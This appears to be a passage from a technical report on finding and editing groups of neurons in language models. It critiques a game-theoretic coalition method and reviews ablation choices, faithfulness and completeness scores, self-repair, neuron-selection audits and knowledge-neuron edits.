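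This example uses six neurons, A to F, and counts only the best two partners to keep it small. The invented pair scores are 0.9 for A–B, 0.8 for A–C, 0.7 for B–C, 0.6 for D–E, 0.5 for A–F, 0.4 for C–D and 0.2 for E–F. All other pairs score 0. The first round draws the four sets {A, B, C}, {A, D, F}, {C, D, E} and {B, E, F}. For A, the value of {A, B, C} is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, and the value of {A, D, F} is the average of 0.5 and 0.

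| Neuron | Value of its sampled sets | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A, B, C}: 0.85; {A, D, F}: 0.25 | B, C |
| B | {A, B, C}: 0.80; {B, E, F}: 0 | A, C |
| C | {A, B, C}: 0.75; {C, D, E}: 0.20 | A, B |
| D | {C, D, E}: 0.50; {A, D, F}: 0 | C, E |
| E | {C, D, E}: 0.30; {B, E, F}: 0.10 | C, D |
| F | {A, D, F}: 0.25; {B, E, F}: 0.10 | A, D |

A, B and C point only to one another, so they become the first coalition. D and E point to each other, but both also point to C.

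The second round draws {D, E}, {D, E, F} and {E, F} from the remaining three neurons. For D, the pair {D, E} is worth 0.6 and the trio 0.3. For E, {D, E} is worth 0.6, the trio 0.4 and {E, F} 0.2. D and E now point only to each other, so they become a coalition. F points to E, which is unavailable after this round, so F ends up alone.

This partition isn't core stable. A and B would each get 0.9 as a pair, compared with 0.85 and 0.80 in their current coalition, so {A, B} blocks it. The algorithm missed this because it never drew {A, B} in the first round.

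The result also depends on how a neuron's values for its partners are combined, which Chowdhury and colleagues define inconsistently. The example follows their algorithm listing, which averages over however many partners are present, up to $k$. The formula in their main text always divides by $k$. Under that rule, {A, B} is worth only 0.45 to A and doesn't block. The second round also ends differently, because E now gets 0.4 from the trio and 0.3 from the pair, so F joins the group. Their proof that the algorithm's guarantee applies uses a third version, a plain sum, and assumes that adding a neuron to a group never lowers the group's value to its other members. Averaging breaks this assumption, since adding C to {A, B} lowers the group's value to A from 0.9 to 0.85.

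The September 2025 preprint also argued, wrongly, that the algorithm suits any game in which a player adds up the scores of all its partners. In such a game, a player would prefer two partners with scores of 0.5 to one with 0.9, but the algorithm relies on the best partners determining the player's preference. The conference version drops that argument and uses the top partners instead.

### Experiments on ranking models

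Chowdhury and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA in feed-forward layers 7 to 14, where earlier work had found the strongest activity related to ranking. Chowdhury (2025) reports in *Reverse-Engineering LLMs* that even LoRA with $r = 1$ captured most of the ranking performance in that work.

Each model received a search query and a passage and had to output one number. There were three versions of the task:

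- the share of the query's words that appear in the passage
- how often the query's words appear, relative to the passage's length
- how relevant the passage is to the query, for ranking search results

The training data were 500,000 query–passage pairs from MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches. The test data were a separate set of queries with human relevance judgements.

The search drew 800,000 sets of 2 to 10 neurons. On four A100 GPUs, it took 90 minutes with OCA and 280 minutes with PAS. In each layer it found about 500 coalitions with more than one member, which covered some 14,000 neurons, or about 28 per coalition. About 100 of the coalitions were pairs, and one had more than 150 members.

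For comparison, Chowdhury and colleagues grouped the same neurons at random and with two standard clustering algorithms, k-means and hierarchical clustering. They then ran three tests. In the ablation test, they reset one group to its weights from before fine-tuning and measured how much performance fell. For ranking, they measured performance with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are nearer the top. For the other two tasks, they measured the drop as the rise in squared error.

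The second test compared a group's average activation with a list of standard retrieval statistics, such as how many query words a passage contains, and recorded the best match. The third used a linear regression to predict the task's target from the average activations of all groups. Both tests measure fit by $R^2$, the share of variation explained. The ranges below cover all tasks and, for the first two measures, all models.

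| Grouping method | Performance drop | Match with a retrieval statistic ($R^2$) | Prediction of the target ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00–0.02 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.08–0.12 |
| K-means | 0.02–0.04 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.15–0.21 |
| Hierarchical | 0.03–0.04 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Coalitions (OCA) | 0.06–0.10 | 0.38–0.49 | 0.33–0.38 |
| Coalitions (PAS) | 0.10–0.17 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.42–0.47 |

The coalitions did better on every measure in every model, and the gaps are far larger than the reported uncertainty. Chowdhury also mentions a comparison with SAEs, but the results in the conference paper include no SAE baseline. That comparison would be useful to someone editing a model, since SAE features are the main alternative to neurons as the units to edit.

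The ablation effect is surprisingly large. Fine-tuning raised Llama's ranking score from 0.18 to 0.75, a gain of 0.57. Resetting one coalition lowered the score by 0.14, about a quarter of the gain, although an average coalition contains only 0.2% of the neurons in one of eight fine-tuned layers. At that rate, resetting four coalitions would erase the entire gain, and each layer has about 500. Resetting random groups of the same sizes barely lowered the score, which suggests that the skill isn't so fragile that disturbing any small group would damage it. Chowdhury and colleagues don't explain how they combined the drops from hundreds of coalitions into one figure. The figure is much easier to believe if it describes only selected coalitions, but an editor could then learn little from it about the typical one.

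The way PAS is estimated could also explain the result. The estimate multiplies the changes that fine-tuning made to two neurons' activations, so two neurons that both changed a lot can get a very high score. The search may then put such neurons in the same coalitions. Resetting one of these coalitions would undo a lot of fine-tuning even if its members did not interact. The random groups match the coalitions in size but not in how much their neurons changed. A better control would also match the groups on their members' individual effects, so that any remaining difference would have to come from the combination.

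It is also unclear whether the ablation test measured the model's final output or the score read out directly after a layer, because the formula for the drop uses the same symbol, $\ell$, as that score. If the test used the score, the drops leave out any compensation by later layers and could overstate the damage to the final output.

### The digit network

The conference version adds the digit experiment, which uses MNIST, a standard image collection. The network has no attention layers and classifies 98.8% of the test images correctly. Coalitions in the two control networks are much less pure, which is good evidence that the search responds to something the original network learned.

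It also did well against other ways of grouping neurons. Average digit purity, the share of the most common digit among a group's top images, was 0.86 for PAS coalitions, 0.71 for OCA coalitions, 0.52 for hierarchical clusters and 0.18 for random groups. Removing one PAS coalition lowered accuracy by an average of 0.91 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for a hierarchical cluster and 0.18 for a random group. This comparison is cleaner than the one in the language models because Chowdhury and colleagues averaged over all coalitions in the middle layers and roughly matched group sizes, but the effects are much smaller.

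Some coalitions tracked shapes. One responded mainly to 0 and 8, which share a round loop, and another to 3 and 7, which share a bar at the top. A coalition can therefore have a clear function despite a low purity score.

However, the players in this experiment are the 256 entries of the network's residual stream, not neurons in the sense used for the language models. In a language model, an entry of the residual stream carries contributions from many layers, and no single column of weights belongs to it, so deleting a group of entries differs from deleting a group of neurons. The experiment is stronger evidence for the search procedure than for the particular groups found in Llama or Mistral.

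### Following coalitions through the layers

Chowdhury and colleagues also traced how coalitions in one layer connect to those in the next. For a coalition $C$ and a later coalition $C'$, they calculate an interaction mass:

$$M(C,C') = \frac{1}{|C|\,|C'|}\sum_{p}\sum_{q \in C'}\big(|W_{\text{up}}[q,p]| + |W_{\text{gate}}[q,p]|\big)\,A_p.$$

Here $p$ runs over entries of the residual stream, $A_p$ is the typical size of entry $p$, and the two weights determine how strongly neuron $q$ reads that entry. The researchers calculate how much coalition $C$ writes to each entry. An algorithm then pairs coalitions in the two layers to maximize the total interaction mass.

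For each pair of coalitions, $\alpha$ is the share of the earlier one's output that goes to the later one, and $\beta$ is the share of the later one's input that comes from the earlier one. A share is high at 0.7 or above and low at 0.1 or below. The coalition persists if both shares are high and vanishes if both are low. A low $\alpha$ with a high $\beta$ counts as a split, and a high $\alpha$ with a low $\beta$ counts as a merger.

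Across the three models and tasks, 47–78% of coalitions vanished from one layer to the next and 17–51% split. Only 1–12% persisted, and almost none merged. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that later feed-forward layers mostly filter and refine features rather than build new ones.

The measure makes vanishing very likely, though. If a coalition's output reached the 500 or so coalitions in the next layer evenly, each would receive 0.2% of it, and persistence requires 70%. Because the formula uses the absolute values of all the weights, many small, irrelevant connections add up and spread the output across coalitions. Chowdhury and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and note that the residual stream carries a neuron's output to every later layer. A coalition in layer 8 whose output matters in layer 20 can therefore count as vanished in layer 9.

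They report no such figures for random groups, which would show how often groups seem to vanish under this measure as a baseline. The categories also omit shares between 0.1 and 0.7, yet the published percentages add up to 100. The low rate of persistence is therefore weak evidence that features disappear, and a poor basis for deciding whether two models contain the same group.

### Why the synergy should be zero

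The definition of PAS has a more basic problem, which follows from the sum that gives a feed-forward layer's output. Let $r$ be the residual stream before the feed-forward layer adds its output, and let $v$ and $b$ be the weights of the copied scoring head. The score after the layer is

$$\ell = v \cdot \Big(r + \sum_i g_i w_i\Big) + b.$$

Resetting neuron $i$ replaces $g_i w_i$ with its value from before fine-tuning, $g_i^0 w_i^0$. This lowers the score by

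$$\delta_i = v \cdot \big(g_i w_i - g_i^0 w_i^0\big).$$

Neurons in the same layer don't take one another's outputs as input, so $\delta_i$ is the same whether or not neuron $j$ has its old weights. Resetting both lowers the score by $\delta_i + \delta_j$, and the PAS formula becomes

$$\ell - (\ell - \delta_i) - (\ell - \delta_j) + (\ell - \delta_i - \delta_j) = 0.$$

This holds for every pair and every input. The estimate from second derivatives is also zero, because a linear function has no second derivatives. Yet Chowdhury and colleagues report average pair scores between 0.09 and 0.16 for PAS coalitions, so the implementation must differ from the published formula.

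The most likely difference is a normalization step. Llama and Mistral rescale the residual stream before the final head, and someone who copies the head may well copy this step too. Rescaling makes every neuron's effect depend on the others, because each neuron changes the length of the vector.

Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 12), which has length 13, and the head's score is the first entry divided by the length. One neuron supplies the 3 and another supplies the 4. The score is 3/13, or 0.231. Removing the first neuron lowers it to 0, and removing only the second raises it to 0.243 because the vector is shorter. With both removed, the score is 0. The pair score is therefore 0.231 − 0 − 0.243 + 0 = −0.012, even though the second neuron adds nothing to the first entry.

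Such an interaction is real, but it mostly reflects how much the two neurons change the vector's length and wouldn't mean that they compute something together. The code may instead have measured the model's final output, where later layers can create genuine interactions, which would be more useful to someone editing the model. Checking the paper's linked code for either difference would settle the matter fairly quickly.

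The preprint instead describes the ablation behind the synergy scores as setting activations to zero, but it reports identical numbers. Under a linear readout, zeroing also gives a synergy of exactly zero, so the different description doesn't explain the nonzero scores.

OCA avoids the problem because it never uses the readout. Coalitions found with OCA still had two to three times the ablation effect of the clusters, so the coalition approach doesn't depend entirely on PAS. But OCA is nearly a correlation score, so good results from it would suggest that the search algorithm finds better groups among neurons that fire together, not that it finds synergy.

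### What the stability guarantee covers

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". If $D$ is the procedure that draws the random sets, a partition $\pi$ is $\varepsilon$-PAC stable when

$$\Pr_{S \sim D}\,[\,S \text{ blocks } \pi\,] \le \varepsilon.$$

Chowdhury and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and allowed a 10% chance of failure, so with 90% confidence, at most one in ten randomly drawn sets would block the partition. The guarantee covers sets that the procedure is likely to draw, and few of those are good groups of neurons.

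A random set of 2 to 10 neurons contains 18.3 pairs on average, so 800,000 sets contain 14.7 million pairs. After removing repeats, these cover about 13% of the 103 million pairs in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each neuron appears with only about 1,900 of its 14,335 possible partners. The chance that any of the sets contains a given neuron and its three best partners is about 1 in 43 million.

These figures assume, as the main text describes, that every set of a given size is equally likely. An appendix instead describes a procedure that favours sets with high scores and would therefore find good partners more often.

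More samples wouldn't necessarily help. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) proves that the number needed for PAC stability grows only in proportion to the number of players, and 800,000 sets amount to 56 per neuron. But the guarantee itself is weak. Suppose the pair scores were pure noise and someone divided the layer into random groups of 28. A random set of ten would be better for any given member than its own group at most a quarter of the time, because its own group contains three times as many possible partners. The set would block only if it were better for all ten neurons at once, so even a meaningless partition would probably pass.

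Sampling may also be unnecessary here. It is meant for preferences that nobody can list, but the algorithm takes the complete table of pair scores as input, so it could look up each neuron's best three remaining partners directly. Under the main text's definition of value, the resulting partition would be exactly core stable. Neurons in the first coalition would already have their best possible partners. Neurons in the second could gain only by joining someone from the first, who would not gain, and so on down the list. Running this version and comparing the coalitions would show how much the random draws affected the published groups. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds, which shows that the scores are reproducible, but they don't report whether the same neurons end up together each time.

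### Synergy scores that don't fit together

Chowdhury and colleagues summarize the interactions within each coalition in two ways. Let $\psi(i)$ be the average effect of resetting neuron $i$, and let $\psi(i,j)$ be the interaction defined in the same way as PAS. The two summaries are

$$\text{Pair}(C) = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j}\psi(i,j)}{|C|\,(|C|-1)}, \qquad \text{Ratio}(C) = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j}\psi(i,j)}{\sum_i \psi(i)}.$$

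PAS coalitions had the highest average Pair scores (0.09–0.16) and Ratio scores (0.81–0.89). This is expected because the search uses PAS to choose the groups, so the result is a check that the algorithm works, not independent evidence of cooperation.

The results for k-means are harder to explain. Its average Pair score was negative for every model and task, between −0.23 and −0.13, while its average Ratio was positive, between 0.31 and 0.38. The two scores have the same numerator, and the denominator of Pair is always positive. So for any single group, the signs can differ only if the separate effects in the denominator of Ratio add up to a negative number, meaning that resetting the neurons one at a time raises the score overall. PAS coalitions have positive averages on both scores, which suggests positive separate effects. But both methods divide up the same neurons, so the separate effects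 add up to nearly the same total for both.

An average over many groups can hide large differences between them, so this isn't a strict contradiction. But the magnitudes are also odd. If a coalition of 30 neurons in Llama had the average Pair score of 0.12 and the average Ratio of 0.86 for the query-word task, the neurons' separate effects would add up to about 121. Resetting a single neuron would change the score after the layer by about 4, even though the task's target lies between 0 and 1. The high Pair scores may come mainly from very small coalitions, or the published formulas may differ from the ones that produced the numbers.

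Random groups had Pair scores of about zero, higher than those of either clustering method. Chowdhury and colleagues report an average Pair advantage of 0.29 "over the strongest baseline", but an appendix shows that this figure compares PAS coalitions with k-means. The advantage over random groups is about 0.13.

### How far the comparisons hold

The clustering baselines have the same number of groups as the coalition method, but the groups differ in size. K-means and hierarchical clusters in the language models mostly had 20 to 45 neurons, while coalitions ranged from pairs to more than 150. If the ablation figures give extra weight to the largest coalitions, the comparison favors the coalition method. Size could explain part of the gap between coalitions and clusters, because removing 150 related neurons should do more damage than removing 30. It can't explain all of the coalitions' effect,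 since random groups of the same sizes had almost no effect. The digit experiment, where sizes were roughly matched, gave a result in the same direction as the main experiment, but in a much smaller network.

Some of the fine-tuned models had also barely learned their tasks. The share of query words in a passage always lies between 0 and 1, so a model that always answered 0.5 would have a squared error of at most 0.25. After fine-tuning, the error was 0.05 for Pythia, 0.52 for Llama and 10.94 for Mistral, so Mistral's typical answer was off by about 3.3. Resetting a coalition in Mistral raised the error by 0.13, or about 1%, which is weak evidence of how the model computes the share. On word frequency, Mistral's error was 22.23 and Llama's was 4.49, and only Pythia learned the task well.

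These errors come from models trained for 0.3 epochs (passes through the data), but the main text describes training for three. The coalition experiments may therefore have used better models than the ones whose errors were published.

Relevance ranking doesn't have this problem. Fine-tuning raised all three models' ranking scores from 0.18 to about 0.75. Resetting an OCA coalition lowered the score by 0.09 or 0.10, compared with 0.03 or 0.04 for clusters and at most 0.02 for random groups. This is the best evidence in the paper that the search finds groups that matter to the newly trained skill, because the models had learned the task and the additivity problem doesn't affect the pair score used here.

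## Testing what a group does before changing it

Before deleting a group of neurons that clearly matters to a skill, an editor needs to know whether other neurons could take over and what else the group does. A simple ablation is the natural first test, but its result can depend on how the ablation is done.

### Choosing an ablation

Ablation replaces a group's activations with other values, such as zero, their average, or their values from before fine-tuning. Researchers also often use resampling, which copies the activations from another prompt. Resampling gives each neuron a realistic value, but the result depends on which prompt the values come from.

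Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that these replacements can do much more than remove a signal. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on a true statement, $a'$ its activation on a false version of the same statement, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the false statement. If the neuron's activation is 4 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −3, so it signals "false" three times as strongly as a real false statement would. If the activations are 3.1 and 2.9, the dose is −30. Mean ablation is usually gentler, but not always. If the neuron averages 3.2 over other text, the dose is 0.2 for the first pair,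 which nearly removes the difference. For the second pair it is 2, which makes the "true" signal stronger than before.

The choice of ablation method can determine whether an effect appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits extracted from one band of inputs work better on that band. They did in every model under resampling, but the advantage wasn't significant in any model under mean ablation, and it reversed in two models under zero ablation. Strong effects can still appear under several methods. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add 1 to every sum. Zero, mean and prompt-specific ablation of the responsible attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) all made the model return to ordinary addition in 100% of cases.

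Zero ablation has exactly the same effect as deleting a group, so it suits an editor who plans to do that. It is a poor measure of what the group normally contributes, which mean ablation or resampling estimates better. However, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that mean ablation can put the model in a state that real text never produces, and that it removes variation the model may depend on. Restoring the earlier weights suits an editor who wants to undo only the fine-tuning.

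### Faithfulness and completeness

Two scores summarize how well a group accounts for a behaviour. Let $m(M)$ be the full model's preference for the right answer and $m(\varnothing)$ its preference when every unit under study is ablated. Let $m(C)$ be the preference when only group $C$ keeps its normal activations, and $m(\bar C)$ the preference when only $C$ loses them. Arora and colleagues use

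$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, despite the name.

Suppose the full model scores *have* 4.0 points above *has*, and the gap falls to 0.5 when every neuron is set to its average. With only the group working, the gap is 3.3, so faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. With only the group ablated, the gap is 1.2, so completeness is (1.2 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. Deleting this group would therefore remove most of the behaviour. If ablating the group had left the gap at 3.3, completeness would also be 0.8. Deleting the group would then achieve little, because the rest of the network could also produce the behaviour. Completeness therefore matters more than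 faithfulness when the aim is to remove a behaviour.

Faithfulness can also be high because the ablation silenced units that worked against the behaviour. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a set of attention heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that preserved accuracy well when all other heads were set to zero. Removing this set did much less damage than removing the heads identified as the circuit.

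Completeness can be negative. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 should continue with *Mary*. Earlier research identified 26 of its 144 attention heads as the circuit for this task. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the preference for the right name fell by 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads, by 4.75 when they ablated only the 26, and by 1.44 when they ablated only the others. These figures give the circuit a faithfulness of 0.61 and a completeness of −0.29. Completeness is negative because the other heads, which help when the circuit is intact, push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

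The scores also depend on which units the ablation leaves intact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests a group of neurons by replacing the activations of the other feed-forward neurons from layer 16 onwards with their averages, while attention heads and earlier layers work normally. A high score means only that the group is enough when those other components are intact. The averages come from matching token positions in separate arithmetic problems, so the test prompts don't affect them.

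### Removing neurons together and separately

Faithfulness and completeness describe the group as a whole. An editor can test how its members interact by removing them one at a time and then together. The table gives three invented cases, where each number is the drop in preference for the right verb.

| Case | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Joint effect minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
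| Redundant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
| Synergistic | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

Single tests are enough only in the additive case. Someone who ranks neurons by single ablations would discard both redundant neurons and miss the behaviour. In the synergistic case, the editor can delete either neuron and spare the other for whatever else it does. The last column is negative here because once one neuron is gone, removing the other has no further effect. (The pair score in the coalition method subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the signs.)

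Redundancy is easy to find in real models. In the task with Mary and John, Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) ablated the three attention heads that do most to write the right name to the output. The preference for *Mary* fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating these heads together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

### Predicting joint effects by addition

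Testing every combination is impractical, since 200 candidate neurons form 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million trios. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry proposed a shortcut called COAR (component attribution via regression) in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024). It ablates a random 5% or 10% of a model's components, records the output for a given input, and repeats this many thousands of times. A linear regression then gives each component a score, and the predicted effect of removing any set of components is the sum of their scores.

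This worked fairly well on image classifiers. In a vision transformer with 82,944 components, each a row of a weight matrix, the predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the true results after removing 5% of the components. Predictions made by adding up the effects of single ablations had a correlation of 0.65. In ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.34. Shah and colleagues also used the scores to choose edits. Deleting eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters cut its accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without lowering its overall accuracy. They report that the scores are also predictive for two language models, but their main tests are on images.

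A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained. The predictions also got worse when more components were removed. With 10% removed, the correlation fell to 0.58 for the vision transformer and 0.48 for ResNet-50. Shah and colleagues suggest that linear scores may be too simple to capture how components combine.

Adding scores can greatly underestimate the effect of removing redundant neurons. If COAR removes 5% of components at random in each run, only about 5% of the runs that remove neuron A in the table also remove its backup. A's score would be about 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.19, and adding the two neurons' scores would predict an effect of 0.38 for removing both, when the real effect is 2.0. This error hardly lowers the average accuracy on random sets, because few of them contain both neurons. But an editor would deliberately group related neurons, and addition is least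 reliable for such groups.

*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) extends COAR with terms for joint effects in models that classify particle jets. It argues that pairwise links can't distinguish one three-way effect from three separate pairwise effects. Gong and colleagues' method is more practical for an editor who already has a group in mind. They remove the whole group once, then measure whether each remaining unit has become more important. This captures every interaction between that unit and the group without testing each combination separately.

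### When later layers compensate

Removing a unit often does less damage than its own contribution would suggest, because later layers make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. Suppose one neuron adds 3 points to the preference for *True*, and a later neuron subtracts 1 in response. Deleting the first neuron removes its 3 points, but the later neuron then stops subtracting 1, so the preference falls by only 2.

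Ahmad and colleagues found later units opposing the signal from earlier neurons in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which were judging statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53–57% of the verdict. Of 81 later units that these neurons could reach, 52 opposed the signal roughly in proportion to its strength, and 16 amplified it. The opposing units were already active in the intact model, which suggests that what looks like repair when the neurons are removed is mostly this opposition stopping. The evidence is unusually relevant because many of the units are feed-forward neurons, but it comes from one task with a one-word answer.

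Some backups also seem to contribute more when the main heads are removed. After Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the model lost a further 0.57 points. In the same circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the main heads increased one backup's effect from 0.05 to 0.31 but left the effects of three others about the same. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both mechanisms in the model Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information were removed one by one, backups contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying almost completely stopped doing so.

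The measured effect of an ablation on the model's final output includes this compensation, so it correctly predicts what the same deletion would do, but it doesn't show how much the group normally contributes.

Compensating units are hard to find in advance because a backup that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant unit. By measuring after the removal, Gong and colleagues ranked a real backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Their method needs two runs of the model per candidate, which is manageable for 144 heads but takes a lot of compute for 458,752 neurons. Comparing gradient scores before and after the removal worked almost as well, at 94%, and would be much more practical for neurons.

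### Groups that look single-purpose on one dataset

A group can pass these tests on one dataset and still have other functions. If the examples cover too narrow a range, a unit can seem to represent only one thing. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem, called an interpretability illusion, in the language model BERT in 2021. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finding that one neuron in the image model ResNet-50 responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Someone who tested that neuron only on photos of cosmetics would take it for a lipstick detector.

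A group can also change from one prompt to the next. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the top-scoring 10% of feed-forward neurons on each of 1,000 prompts per task, for six tasks and five models. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's selection. When the units were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, recurring units made up 78–89%. Even so, ablating a task's recurring neurons usually hurt that task far more than ablating another task's neurons did, while circuits of heads and layers weren't specific in this way.

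Part of the low overlap is probably noise, because 10% of the neurons in these models is at least 23,000 per prompt, and many of those must have tiny effects. But when Li and Subramani tried smaller selections, recurring neurons were still much rarer than recurring heads and layers. An editor should therefore choose neurons by their effect across many prompts, because a group found on a single prompt will probably miss other versions of the behaviour.

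### An audit of ways to choose neurons

All these tests start from a group that some method has selected. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven selection methods by deleting the weight-matrix rows each one chose, in both attention and feed-forward layers. In the feed-forward layers, zeroing either a neuron's gate row or its up row silences the neuron, because its activation is the product of the values computed from the two rows.

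Four of the methods use no gradients: random scores, the size of the weights, the average activation, and Wanda, which combines the sizes of weights and inputs. The others are integrated gradients, LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation, on which RelP builds), and a ranking that combines the two. In five base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, Eswar and colleagues deleted the rows that each method ranked least important, which should do little damage if the method is good. The results for Llama 3.1 8B use perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better.

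| Method | Agreement between rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after deleting the "least important" 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Combined ranking | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two methods with the most stable rankings were by far the worst at finding rows the model could do without, so getting the same neurons every time does not prove that they matter.

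The second experiment deleted rows to make models refuse harmful requests more often. In four chat models, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that contributed more to compliance with harmful requests than with similar harmless ones, and set those rows to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the rows chosen by the three attribution methods raised refusals of requests involving hate or crime to 82–95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Before the edit, it had refused 49% of the hateful requests. Deleting rows chosen by average activation instead lowered the refusal rate for hateful requests to 12%.

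As a control for the LRP edits to this model, Eswar and colleagues also deleted random rows, taking the same number from each layer. The model refused 93% of requests involving crime after the real edit and 26% after the random ones, so the choice of rows clearly mattered. They reported the best of 36 settings for each edit, which probably inflates the results, but nearby settings were only 10 to 20 percentage points worse. The edits also weakened other abilities, including school mathematics.

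The top 1% of rows chosen by LRP and by integrated gradients overlapped by only 3–6%, yet editing either set produced refusals. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the editor has found the only neurons responsible. This is a serious problem for removing a behaviour, though not for installing one, because other neurons may be able to keep the behaviour going. Eswar and colleagues didn't test whether any of their groups was necessary.

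RelP scores may predict ablation effects well for one kind of unit but not for another. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared RelP scores with measured ablation effects for learned edits to the residual stream in two recent models, and found median rank correlations of only 0.18 and 0.16. RelP did much better on neurons in the verb agreement experiment, so an editor should check a sample of scores against real ablations for each new model and type of unit.

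### The minimum evidence for an edit

Before making a group edit permanent, an editor should have at least four kinds of evidence:

1. Results on a second dataset. It should express the same behaviour in different words and formats, and the editor should also run the group on ordinary text to look for unrelated uses. Eswar and colleagues tested their edits on a separate collection of harmful requests. This mattered because they had selected rows using typical opening words of refusals, and the classifier that judged the answers was sensitive to the same phrases.

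2. Matched random controls. These should have the same number of neurons in the same layers, and several random draws are better than one. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used a stricter control in an image model, with random changes of the same size and position as each ablation. Compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, and the size of the disturbance didn't explain it.

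3. Interventions in both directions. The editor should remove the group's activity where the behaviour occurs and copy it into prompts where the behaviour is absent. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one head in GPT-2 scored 0.29 by removal and 2.58 by restoration. The two rankings of heads agreed almost perfectly for verb agreement, where the paired prompts differ by one word. For two tasks with less similar prompts, the correlation fell to 0.15 and 0.10 in larger versions of GPT-2.

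4. Repeated selection. The editor should choose the group again from new prompts, with new random seeds and preferably with a second method, then test whether the new group has the same effect. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) adds a useful check, which is to swap the labels within pairs at random and run the whole selection again. If the search finds equally effective groups with meaningless labels, the original result probably came from the search.

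## What editing facts in place has shown

Researchers have tried to edit facts locally more often than anything else in a language model. Facts are convenient targets because each has one right answer, so a script can check that answer, rephrased versions of the question, and similar facts that should stay the same. The experiments also test an assumption behind any plan to edit neuron groups, that finding the part of a model that produces an answer shows which part to change.

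### Knowledge neurons

The first well-known attempt worked with small groups of neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each feed-forward neuron with integrated gradients. If $g_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P$ the probability of the right answer, the score is

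$$\text{Attr}(g_i) = g_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha g_i)}{\partial g_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Since only one neuron changes in this formula, the integral equals $P(g_i) - P(0)$, the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron alone. Like any single ablation, the score therefore misses neurons that compensate for each other.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues used several differently worded prompts and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left about four of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09.

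Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same edits to neurons chosen by the size of their activation had almost no effect. These are relative changes, so a 29% drop lowers a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which often leaves the right answer as the most likely one.

Dai and colleagues also made permanent edits. To replace a fact, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output columns and added eight times the new answer's. BERT then ranked the new answer first in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. To erase a whole relation, they zeroed the columns of 20 neurons, which this report calls a group deletion. For places of work, this raised perplexity by 141% on the target facts and by 10% on other relations. For places of birth, the increases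 were 107% and 1%, but perplexity on those facts was already 1,450 before the edit, so BERT had barely learned them.

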